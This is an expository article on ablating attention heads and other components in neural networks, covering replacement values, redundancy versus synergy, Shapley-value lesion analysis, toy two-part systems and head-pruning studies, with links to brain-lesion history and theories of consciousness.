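# What Ablating Attention Heads and Other Components Shows About Integration and Modularity in Neural Networks

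## Removing parts of a network, and what integration and modularity mean

Ablation is a method for studying trained neural networks. Researchers switch off one component, such as an attention head or a whole layer, run the network on the same inputs, and measure how much worse the output gets. The simplest use is to find out which components a task needs. Researchers also use ablation to study how a network is organised: whether it combines information across its parts (integration) or divides its work among separable parts (modularity). Some have also used ablation to argue that language models have, or lack, structure that theories of consciousness treat as important.

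All of these uses run into the same puzzle. A network often works almost as well after losing a part. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options. The intact model chose correctly 76% of the time. Keng and Sun ranked its 1,056 components by how useful each looked for the task, then removed some of the top ones one at a time. Removing one attention head lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, but removing any of the others they report lowered it by less than 0.7 points. When they removed the top 20 together, accuracy fell to 20%, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell more gradually when they removed random components.

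A small loss from a single removal could mean that the parts are independent and each adds a little, that they back each other up, or that this particular part was idle. In the jargon case, the losses suggest backup. If removing each of the other 19 components alone had lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, the single losses would add up to about 20 points, but removing the whole group lowered it by 56. This comparison is only suggestive, because accuracy losses need not add up across parts, and a model with 20 components missing is in a state that never occurred in training.

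Some parts of a network are idle on certain inputs, though. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for attention heads with very small outputs in 14 models. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, so the result does not mean that 12% of the heads could be removed permanently. They also cite a head in Llama-2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code from GitHub.

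### What a transformer is made of

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers. A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in ablation studies). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities.

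Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It contains several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and 144 in all. A head computes a vector from each token it has access to, gives each token a weight, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors. The MLP block processes each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a wide row of neurons and adds the result back to the stream.

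One can remove a single head from an attention block, even though each number in the block's output can depend on every head. The block is usually described as setting the results of all its heads side by side and multiplying them by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into slices, one per head. The product is then a sum with a separate term for each head, and removing a head means deleting its term.

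### Ablation as an operation

Let $h_i$ be the result that head $i$ computes and $W_i$ its slice of the output projection. The block adds to the residual stream

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \, h_i W_i$$

where $\xi_i$ is a gate that stands at 1 in the intact model. Setting $\xi_i = 0$ ablates head $i$. Keng and Sun use this form, with the gate closed at every token position, and give each MLP block a gate of its own. The learned weights stay as they were, so opening the gate again restores the model exactly. The gate has to act before the projection mixes the heads, a detail that real code can get wrong, as Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found.

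Closing a head's gate removes the head's own contribution to the final scores, and the size of that contribution is the head's direct effect. It also changes the stream that every later component receives, so their outputs change too. An ablation ordinarily measures the total effect, which is the whole change in the network's output, including what the later components' changes add or offset. If later components compensate for part of the lost contribution (self-repair), the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

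Zero is an odd replacement for a head's output. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda about a head that adds the same constant, say 100, to the stream whatever the input. Later layers come to depend on that constant during training, so the model's output may collapse if it is removed, even though the head carried no information about the input. We can write a head's output on input $x$ as its average plus a deviation, $h_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu_i$ and so removes only the deviation.

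Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, $h_i(x')$, which has the advantage of being a value the head really produces. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) did this by shifting the activations within a batch of 25 inputs, so that each input ran with its neighbour's values.

The choice of replacement value changes the results a great deal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement value can do harm. It deletes the component's information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also mislead the rest of the network, which Li and Janson call spoofing, by making the input look like a different one or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search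 for the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. They compared methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the damage with the best constant was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage that zero ablation caused at that component therefore came from spoofing.

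Zero ablation can still be useful. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studied heads that emerge when developers train models to reason. In early trials, the feasible versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study kept to zero ablation and treated a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal, but it did not claim to measure how much they normally contribute.

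### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top choice is right. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and one can read it as the number of equally likely options among which the model is in effect choosing. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no right answer. It compares the intact model's probabilities $P$ with the ablated model's probabilities $Q$ over all tokens $t$:

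$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and an ablation lowers the probability of the right one from 0.9 to 0.6. The log-probability falls from −0.11 to −0.51, perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.67, and the KL divergence is 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Accuracy does not change, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would report that the ablated part made no difference.

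Huang reports that GPT-2 small got 99.5% on a word-copying task and 0% on simple arithmetic. No ablation can push accuracy below zero, and near 100% a model can lose much of its confidence without changing its answer. The log-probabilities were −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 nats for arithmetic, so they could still rise or fall on both tasks.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on what we compare the ablated model with. Some heads push the model towards wrong answers. Removing one of these heads raises accuracy, but it registers as damage under KL divergence because the model's outputs now differ more from those of the original model.

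### The precedent in brain lesions

This reasoning is older than neural networks. In the early nineteenth century Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains to test Franz Gall's theory that each mental faculty has its own place in the brain. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that Flourens could not make precise lesions and concluded that cognitive functions are spread over the whole cerebrum. *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates' parietal lobe* describes how, in 1861, Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who could say only "tan", found damage in the left frontal lobe, and inferred that the region served speech. Karl Lashley later revived Flourens's view, calling it equipotentiality. Studies of integration and modularity in neural networks raise the same question, and they face the same risk that a removal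 as coarse as Flourens's can make a divided system look uniform.

A single lesion is also weak evidence, because if damage to area A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 may just be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to B does the reverse. The textbook example is damage to Broca's area, which impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs understanding it.

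Removal experiments are easier in some ways in artificial networks, because researchers can remove only the part they choose and then put it back. But clean removals don't by themselves explain how a system works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* removed single transistors from a processor that ran video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing any transistor in a third group stopped only one game, which might suggest that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The paper calls that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and none of them is specific to a game.

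### Mattering, working jointly and forming modules

Ablation studies tend to conflate three claims that require different evidence: that a part matters to the output, that parts work jointly, and that parts form modules.

If removing a part does more damage than removing comparable parts, the part matters. The Donkey Kong transistor, for example, matters to Donkey Kong. Finding no damage is weaker evidence that a part doesn't matter, for the reasons the jargon experiment showed.

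Integration is the degree to which a system's behaviour or causal structure depends on its parts acting together and cannot be split among them. Assessing it requires knowing what the parts do in combination. Parts are redundant if they carry the same information or can do the same job, and synergistic if together they provide information that none of them has alone. *Greater than the parts*, a review of methods for separating these kinds of information, illustrates both with a pair of eyes. You can still see colours with either eye closed, so information about colour is redundant. Fine judgement of depth is synergistic because it depends on comparing the two views.

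*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) describes two simple cases. In the first, two copies of a signal are fully redundant. The second is exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, either one alone gives no information about the output, but together they determine it. Removing one of the two copies changes nothing, so each copy looks idle. Removing one input of the exclusive-or reduces the output to chance, so each input looks solely responsible. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) concludes that when attention heads interact, importance is no longer a property that a head has by itself.

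Older measures of integration do not make this distinction. Brain researchers commonly compute the integration of parts $y_1, \dots, y_K$ as

$$I = \sum_{k} H(y_k) - H(y_1, \dots, y_K)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. *An altered balance of integrated and segregated brain activity is a marker* uses this formula for sleep-deprived people. The quantity is zero when the parts are statistically independent. Take two copies of a fair coin toss: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Now take two separate tosses together with their exclusive-or: 3 − 2 = 1 bit again. A pure backup and a pure combination get the same score. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* notes that the debate over integration in the brain took shape before anyone had a rigorous way to tell redundancy from synergy. A high score of this kind therefore leaves open whether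 the parts do anything together.

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that do distinct jobs and interact weakly. The term can describe a network's wiring or its function, and the two don't always match. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found almost no division of labour in simulated networks with moderately separate wiring. It appeared only when the connections between sub-networks were very sparse. Similarly, attention heads are separate terms in a sum, but we can infer little from this about whether they have separate jobs.

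Double dissociation is the standard test of functional modularity, but it establishes only a limited claim, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes as *relative* functional independence. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules requires much more, including that a module be hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere.

The outcome also depends on what one counts as a part. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that when neurons are not specialised, people wrongly conclude that the computation is not modular. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two with nothing in common, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, removing sets of neurons produced no double dissociation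 (0.00 on their index). They then searched for directions in activation space, each a weighted combination of many neurons, and removed groups of those. The score rose to 0.37 when they allowed only rotations of the space and to 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear change. The computation was therefore partly separable, but into groups of directions rather than groups of neurons. They tested this result on held-out data, which matters because the method searches for directions that separate the tasks.

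Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of GPT-2 small to group its attention heads into communities, according to how well one head's output matches what another head reads. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which let it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Mean-ablating the whole community destroyed 94.7% of this copying ability, while ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers destroyed 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. Removing any one of the other 25 had almost no effect, but the larger loss when the whole community was removed suggests that they act as backups. The experiment does not establish whether the community is a module in the sense of a double dissociation. Of the communities, Wang removed only this one, because its function was known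 in advance, and did not show that removing another spares copying and harms something else.

A system can be both integrated and modular. The common view in neuroscience is that brains are both, with specialised regions whose activity the whole system combines. A neural network could likewise have clearly separated modules and still depend on all of them for any one answer.

### Why theories of consciousness come into it

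The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. The theory identifies consciousness with a system's cause-effect structure, to the extent that this structure cannot be reduced to the structures of separate parts. Its measure, Φ, originally expressed how far the whole is more than the sum of its parts in terms of information, and *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* presents it this way.

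In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes that share one store of limited capacity. According to the theory, the store's contents become conscious by being broadcast to all of these processes.

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A content is access conscious when a system can use it for reasoning, report and the control of action. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. An ablation can show that a model needs some component to report a content or reason with it, which is relevant to access consciousness, but drawing conclusions about phenomenal consciousness from that result requires a further theory.

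## What removal can identify in small systems with a known structure

We can test what ablation reveals by trying it on systems so small that we know how they work. The four systems below have two parts each, A and B, and take random bits as input, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Ablating a part sets its output to 0, and we measure the damage as the loss of accuracy. Each intact system is always right.

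- In the backup, A and B hold copies of the same bit, and the system outputs the larger of the two.
- In the XOR, A and B hold different bits, and the system outputs their exclusive-or (1 if exactly one of them is 1).
- In the chain, A reads a bit, B copies A, and the system outputs whatever B holds.
- In the separate tasks, A reports one bit and B reports another. The score is the average accuracy on the two.

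If we remove A from the backup, B still supplies the bit and accuracy does not change. If we remove both, the output is stuck at 0, which is right half the time, so accuracy falls by 0.5. Removing A from the XOR turns the output into a copy of B's bit, which matches the right answer half the time. Removing A from the chain leaves B with a 0 to copy, so the output is again stuck at 0. With the separate tasks, removing A lowers accuracy on one task from 1 to 0.5 and the average from 1 to 0.75.

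To compare joint and single losses, write $L$ for the loss and define an interaction term:

$$\Delta_{AB} = L(AB) - L(A) - L(B)$$

| System | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Separate tasks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction between two parts is zero when the loss from removing both equals the sum of the losses from removing each alone. It is positive when removing both does more damage than that sum, which is how pair removals expose the backup. The interaction is also positive in trained models that repair themselves. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed eleven heads together from GPT-2 small and measured a loss of 1.30, while the losses from removing each head alone add up to 0.67.

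The chain and the XOR have identical losses, although only the XOR combines information. In the chain, B carries the whole answer and A is just a relay. Any score computed from these losses will be the same for both systems, so a negative interaction is weak evidence of integration.

Even the result for the backup depends on our choice to replace removed parts with 0. If we replace them with 1 instead, removing either copy leaves the output stuck at 1, because the output is the larger of the two bits. Unlike a false 0, a false 1 overrides the good copy, which is a small case of what Li and Janson call spoofing. The losses become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for the XOR, although the wiring has not changed.

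### Causes that a single removal misses

A single ablation applies a philosophical test for causes. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes cases that challenge theories built on this idea. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it together. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so neither throw passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the backup is an example of it. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgements about them.

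Preemption was harder to dismiss. In this version, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had just been. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it.

Later accounts, by Hitchcock and by Halpern and Pearl among others, use the same test, but with other facts held fixed. In the preemption case, we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle. If we then take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause. That won't work for overdetermination, since both rocks do hit, so in Hitchcock's version we suppose, contrary to fact, that Billy never threw. The equivalent in a network is to remove A after removing B.

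The backup becomes a case of preemption if B outputs 1 only when the bit is 1 and A is at 0. The losses from removing A, B and both are again 0, 0 and 0.5. Pair removals thus show that two parts can do the same job, but not whether both were doing it or one was on standby.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to neural networks and argues that ablation studies systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, and either one alone brings it close to its maximum response. Removing one then changes little, so researchers who test one neuron at a time would miss both. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to uncover, because researchers can remove the components they have already found and see whether new ones start to matter. With overdetermination, as in this example, they have no first component to start from. But preemption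 is easier to uncover only when the compensation is incomplete. In the standby system above, removing A does no more visible damage than removing B, so researchers would have no starting point there either.

It is unclear how often single removals miss causes completely. Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output the same way, their effects usually add, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds a threshold, and when many components share a job, each one's effect could fall below it.

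### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

If the loss from removing a part depends on what else is missing, we can measure the part's contribution in every possible context and take an average. The Shapley value does this. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the members. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy when only the parts in the set $S$ are in place. In a system $N$ of $n$ parts, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

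$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what part $i$ adds to the set $S$. To see where the fraction comes from, imagine adding the parts one at a time in a random order. The fraction is the probability that the parts in $S$, and no others, are already there when $i$ arrives. With two parts, A either comes first or joins B:

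$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(AB) - v(B)\bigr]$$

In the backup, A raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 when it is added first and adds nothing when it is added after B, so its value is the average, 0.25. In the XOR and the chain, A adds nothing when it is added first and 0.5 when it is added after B, which also averages 0.25. In the separate tasks, A adds 0.25 in either order. The same holds for B, so every part of every system has a value of 0.25.

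The result follows from two properties of the Shapley value. The values must sum to the difference that all the parts make together, which is 0.5 in each system, and parts with equal contributions must get equal shares. This assigns credit better than single removals, which give none to the two copies in the backup. But backup and joint work differ in how a part's contribution changes from one context to another, and averaging over the contexts removes that information.

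Each part also gets less credit when many parts share a job. A hundred copies of a bit would get 0.005 each. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates this with an orchestra. Each string player has a small Shapley value because the others cover for anyone missing, but the section's values can add up to a large number.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, avoid the averaging by keeping three numbers for each part. Its unique contribution is the least it adds in any context. Its redundancy is what it adds on its own, minus that minimum. Its synergy is the most it adds in any context, minus what it adds on its own. If we apply these definitions to accuracy in the four systems, each part of the backup gets a redundancy of 0.5, each part of the separate tasks gets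 a unique contribution of 0.25, and each part of both the XOR and the chain gets a synergy of 0.5. The three numbers can't distinguish the chain from the XOR because they come only from removals, and both systems respond to removals in the same way.

### Lesions in combination

In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced Shapley values into the study of lesions and called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They tried it on a model of a nervous system and on experiments that had temporarily switched off parts of a brain.

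Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, then applied it to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Earlier researchers had destroyed various sensory neurons with a laser and counted how often the worms reached the source of an attractive chemical. Eight pairs of neurons allow 256 possible combinations, and the data covered 31. Kaufman and colleagues estimated the rest with a statistical model, which explained 65% to 80% of the variation in results held back for testing. One pair of neurons, called ASE, contributed most for all four chemicals. Another, ASH, had a negative value, so on average the worms did better without it. This fits other experiments in which ASH helped worms avoid toxins.

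Researchers can run as many of the missing experiments on an artificial network as their computing time allows. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network of 19 neurons that played the video game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Puzzlingly, removing one neuron along with all 11 of its connections did no harm, but removing only its connection to itself did more harm than removing any other single connection.

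The neuron controlled the action "do nothing". One of the network's inputs excited it, and its self-connection inhibited it. Without the self-connection, the network chose "do nothing" too often and the score collapsed. Removing the excitatory input as well restored the score. The same pattern occurs in brain injuries, where a second lesion sometimes reverses the effect of the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect.

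We can write this in bits too. Let a system report its input correctly unless a signal from A forces the output to 1, and let B block that signal. The losses are 0 without A, 0.5 without B and 0 without both, so the interaction is −0.5. The XOR and the chain have the same interaction, but here B only cancels a disturbance that A creates. Shapley values do help in this case, since B gets +0.25 and A gets −0.25. Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise found a large negative value for the exciting connection, which single removals had rated as unimportant. (They and Kaufman and colleagues define the interaction with the opposite sign, so that backup comes out negative. Fakhar and Hilgetag call a positive value "net-synergy", which is a different quantity from synergy in partial information decomposition.)

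A related effect occurs in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) gave the model sentences like the one about Mary and John and replaced heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on a different prompt. Replacing all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 3.68 points. Replacing only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as performing the task reduced it more. Some of the remaining heads were evidently lowering that preference further when those 26 were disrupted.

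### The cost of trying every combination

Testing the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 runs over the test data. Testing every pair takes 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 runs, which is feasible. But there are $2^{144}$ possible subsets, or about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years.

Removing parts only singly or in pairs misses some backups. If three parts hold copies of a bit, accuracy falls only when all three are removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the loss from removing a set of parts is the sum of the losses from removing each part alone, plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. With three copies, every interaction term is zero except the three-way term, which is +0.5. With an XOR of three bits, each single loss is 0.5, each pair term is −0.5, and the three-way term is also +0.5. Beyond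 pairs, a positive term therefore no longer distinguishes backup from joint work. Aghilar and colleagues prove that standard scores for pairs also fail on the three-bit XOR. Some give every pair a score of zero, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter.

*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues, 2008) estimated how much single removals miss, using a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. Knocking out one gene at a time missed about a third of the genes that contributed to growth. The genes it found accounted for up to 96% of the total contribution, though, so the method gave a fair picture of growth as a whole. It did much worse on the production of particular substances. For some of these, it found only 20% of the contributing genes, which together made up about 40% of the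 contribution. Deutscher and colleagues think the difference arises because growth needs all of the substances at once, so a gene that is essential for any one of them shows up as essential for growth.

They also looked for groups of genes that were lethal to lose together but harmless to lose in any smaller combination. As the groups got larger, lethal ones made up a smaller share of all possible groups, but there were more of them. They estimated that about 200,000 groups of four genes are lethal in this way. A blind search would need more tests per discovery as the groups got larger.

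Researchers therefore sample or narrow the search. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orderings to estimate the Shapley values in their network. Using as many orderings for GPT-2 small's heads would take roughly 144,000 runs. Sampling can give good averages, but it rarely tests any particular pair of heads with the rest of the network intact. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, in which each step adds the component whose removal does the most damage. In the backup example, greedy search fails at the first step because removing either component alone does no damage. Aghilar and colleagues instead tested all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 heads, which they could pick in advance because earlier studies had worked out which heads were likely to matter.

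### Telling the chain from the XOR

No number of removals would distinguish the chain from the XOR, because removals don't show whether A acts through B, as in the chain, or alongside B, as in the XOR. Several other interventions do show this.

The simplest way to distinguish the chain from the XOR is to remove A and measure B instead of the output. B changes in the chain and stays the same in the XOR. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest a general version, which repeats the Shapley analysis with each neuron in turn as the target to measure how much the other neurons contribute to its activity. Mueller did something similar with Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had found a feature in the model's fourth layer that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on this feature instead of on the model's final answer, and found earlier-layer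 detectors for individual numbers and for increasing sequences of numbers.

We can also remove A while holding B at the value it had in the intact system, as philosophers do when they analyze preemption. In the chain, B still sends the right bit and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0, which shows that A has no direct effect on the output. In the XOR, B never depended on A, so the loss stays at 0.5. The same experiment distinguishes the backup system from the standby system. Holding B at its usual value keeps the loss at 0 in the backup system, but in the standby system B's usual value is 0, so the loss rises to 0.5. We could also cut the connection from A to B and leave both parts in place. Integrated information theory defines its measure using cuts of this general kind.

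Restoring a part gives different information from removing one. We can run each system on an input of zeros, which gives an accuracy of 0.5, then set A to the value it would have had on the real input and let B respond. In the chain, B copies the restored value and accuracy returns to 1. In the XOR, accuracy stays at 0.5 because one correct bit doesn't help without the other.

| System | Loss when A is removed | Loss when A is removed and B is held | Gain when A alone is restored |
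|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separate tasks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Interpretability researchers test a component by noising (corrupting it in a working run) or denoising (restoring it in a corrupted run). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the two methods on two simple circuits. If a component needs both of its inputs (an AND gate), noising either input changes the output, but denoising only one does not restore it. If one input is enough (an OR gate), denoising either input restores the output, but noising only one does not change it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) concludes that noising cannot recover a complete OR gate and denoising cannot recover a complete AND gate. It adds that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss backups.

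The loss in the first column minus the gain in the last is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the interaction between a component and its bypass, meaning all the routes around it. This interaction is −0.5 for the backup, +0.5 for the XOR, and 0 for both the chain and the separate tasks. The pair interaction from the earlier table separates the chain from the separate tasks, so the two measures together distinguish all four systems.

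In trained models, the choice between noising and denoising can change which components look important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 medium by each method. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 on a task that required choosing the right name, but 0.996 on a grammar task in which the normal and corrupted prompts differed by one word. The researchers prove that the interaction must be small when the two prompts produce similar activations. A study that uses nearly identical prompts may therefore find almost no interaction in a network that has a lot of it on other inputs.

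They also tested transformers whose structure is known exactly because a tool called Tracr compiled them from short programs. Researchers use such models to check whether their methods find the right components. In 99 of 129 of these models, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components mostly add. A method that relies on additive effects could succeed on all 99 and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

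## Removing single heads, layers and weights from trained models

Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a trained model, as we do for the two-part systems above. Two studies from 2019 set the pattern for removing attention heads from trained models. Both found that a model could lose many heads with little loss in performance, but they removed the heads in different ways, and their results support different conclusions.

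### The 2019 pruning studies

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set heads to zero in two trained models and did not retrain them afterwards. The first model translated from English to French. It had 6 layers of 16 heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence (the encoder's), within the translation so far, and from the translation back to the source. The second was BERT, a Google model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

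They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. When they removed the 96 encoder heads one at a time, only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those improved it. The score fell to around 30 when they removed 80% of the encoder heads together, so the effects of removing single heads are not additive. If they were, removing all 96 would raise the score by about 2.6 points.

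They also removed heads from across the whole model, starting with the ones that seemed least important. To estimate the importance of head $h$, they measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ was to the head's gate $\xi_h$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Taking the absolute value keeps inputs where the head helps from cancelling out inputs where it hurts. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped noticeably, but removing more made it fall sharply. Most layers could also work well with a single head if the other layers kept all of theirs. However, leaving only one head in the last layer of attention from translation to source lowered the translation score by at least 13.5 points.

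Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let further training choose the heads. They took a trained English–Russian model with 48 encoder heads, gave each head a gate $g_i$, and added a penalty for open gates to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. They kept training the encoder while the gates closed, but froze the decoder so that it could not take over the encoder's work. On one translation dataset, the model ended up with 10 heads and its BLEU score fell by 0.15. On film subtitles, it ended up with 4 heads and the score fell by 0.25.

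| Study and model | Heads removed together | Loss | Further training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues, English–French | about 20% of all heads | none noticeable | no |
| Michel and colleagues, BERT | about 40% of all heads | none noticeable | no |
| Voita and colleagues, standard data | 38 of 48 encoder heads | 0.15 BLEU | yes |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | 44 of 48 encoder heads | 0.25 BLEU | yes |

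The further training matters because the surviving heads changed during it. Voita and colleagues had identified heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word, linking a verb to its subject, or picking out the rarest words in a sentence. With 17 heads left, the model still had heads for all of these functions. With fewer, some functions moved to different heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track syntax too. The experiment therefore shows that a few heads are enough for translation once the encoder has adapted, but not that the other heads were unused in the original model.

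The spare heads may also help a model learn. When Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with as few heads as the pruned models had, most scored between 0.15 and 0.5 BLEU lower. Michel and colleagues found that redundancy develops during training. In the first two epochs (passes through the data) of a smaller translation model, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads they removed, however unimportant those heads seemed. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep at least 85% of the score.

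Later writers sometimes merge the two results. Kadem and Zheng cite both studies for the claim that most of a model's heads can be removed without catastrophic loss. That is true of Voita and colleagues' retrained models, but Michel and colleagues concluded that, without retraining, most heads must stay, even though each could be removed on its own. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) makes a related criticism of pruning methods that score each head in isolation, because such scores don't account for heads whose functions overlap.

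### Heads and layers in current models

An attention head compares a query vector with key vectors to set its attention weights, then adds up value vectors using those weights. In many current models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so a single head is no longer a natural unit to remove. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) therefore removes each key-value head along with all the query heads that use it.

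Large groups of heads can look useless when tested on a single benchmark. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, zeroed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, without retraining it. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved by 0.92, but the model reproduced 91.5% fewer known training passages word for word. Chowdhury had used WikiText-103 to decide which heads were redundant, and those heads mattered much more for reciting memorised passages than for predicting that text.

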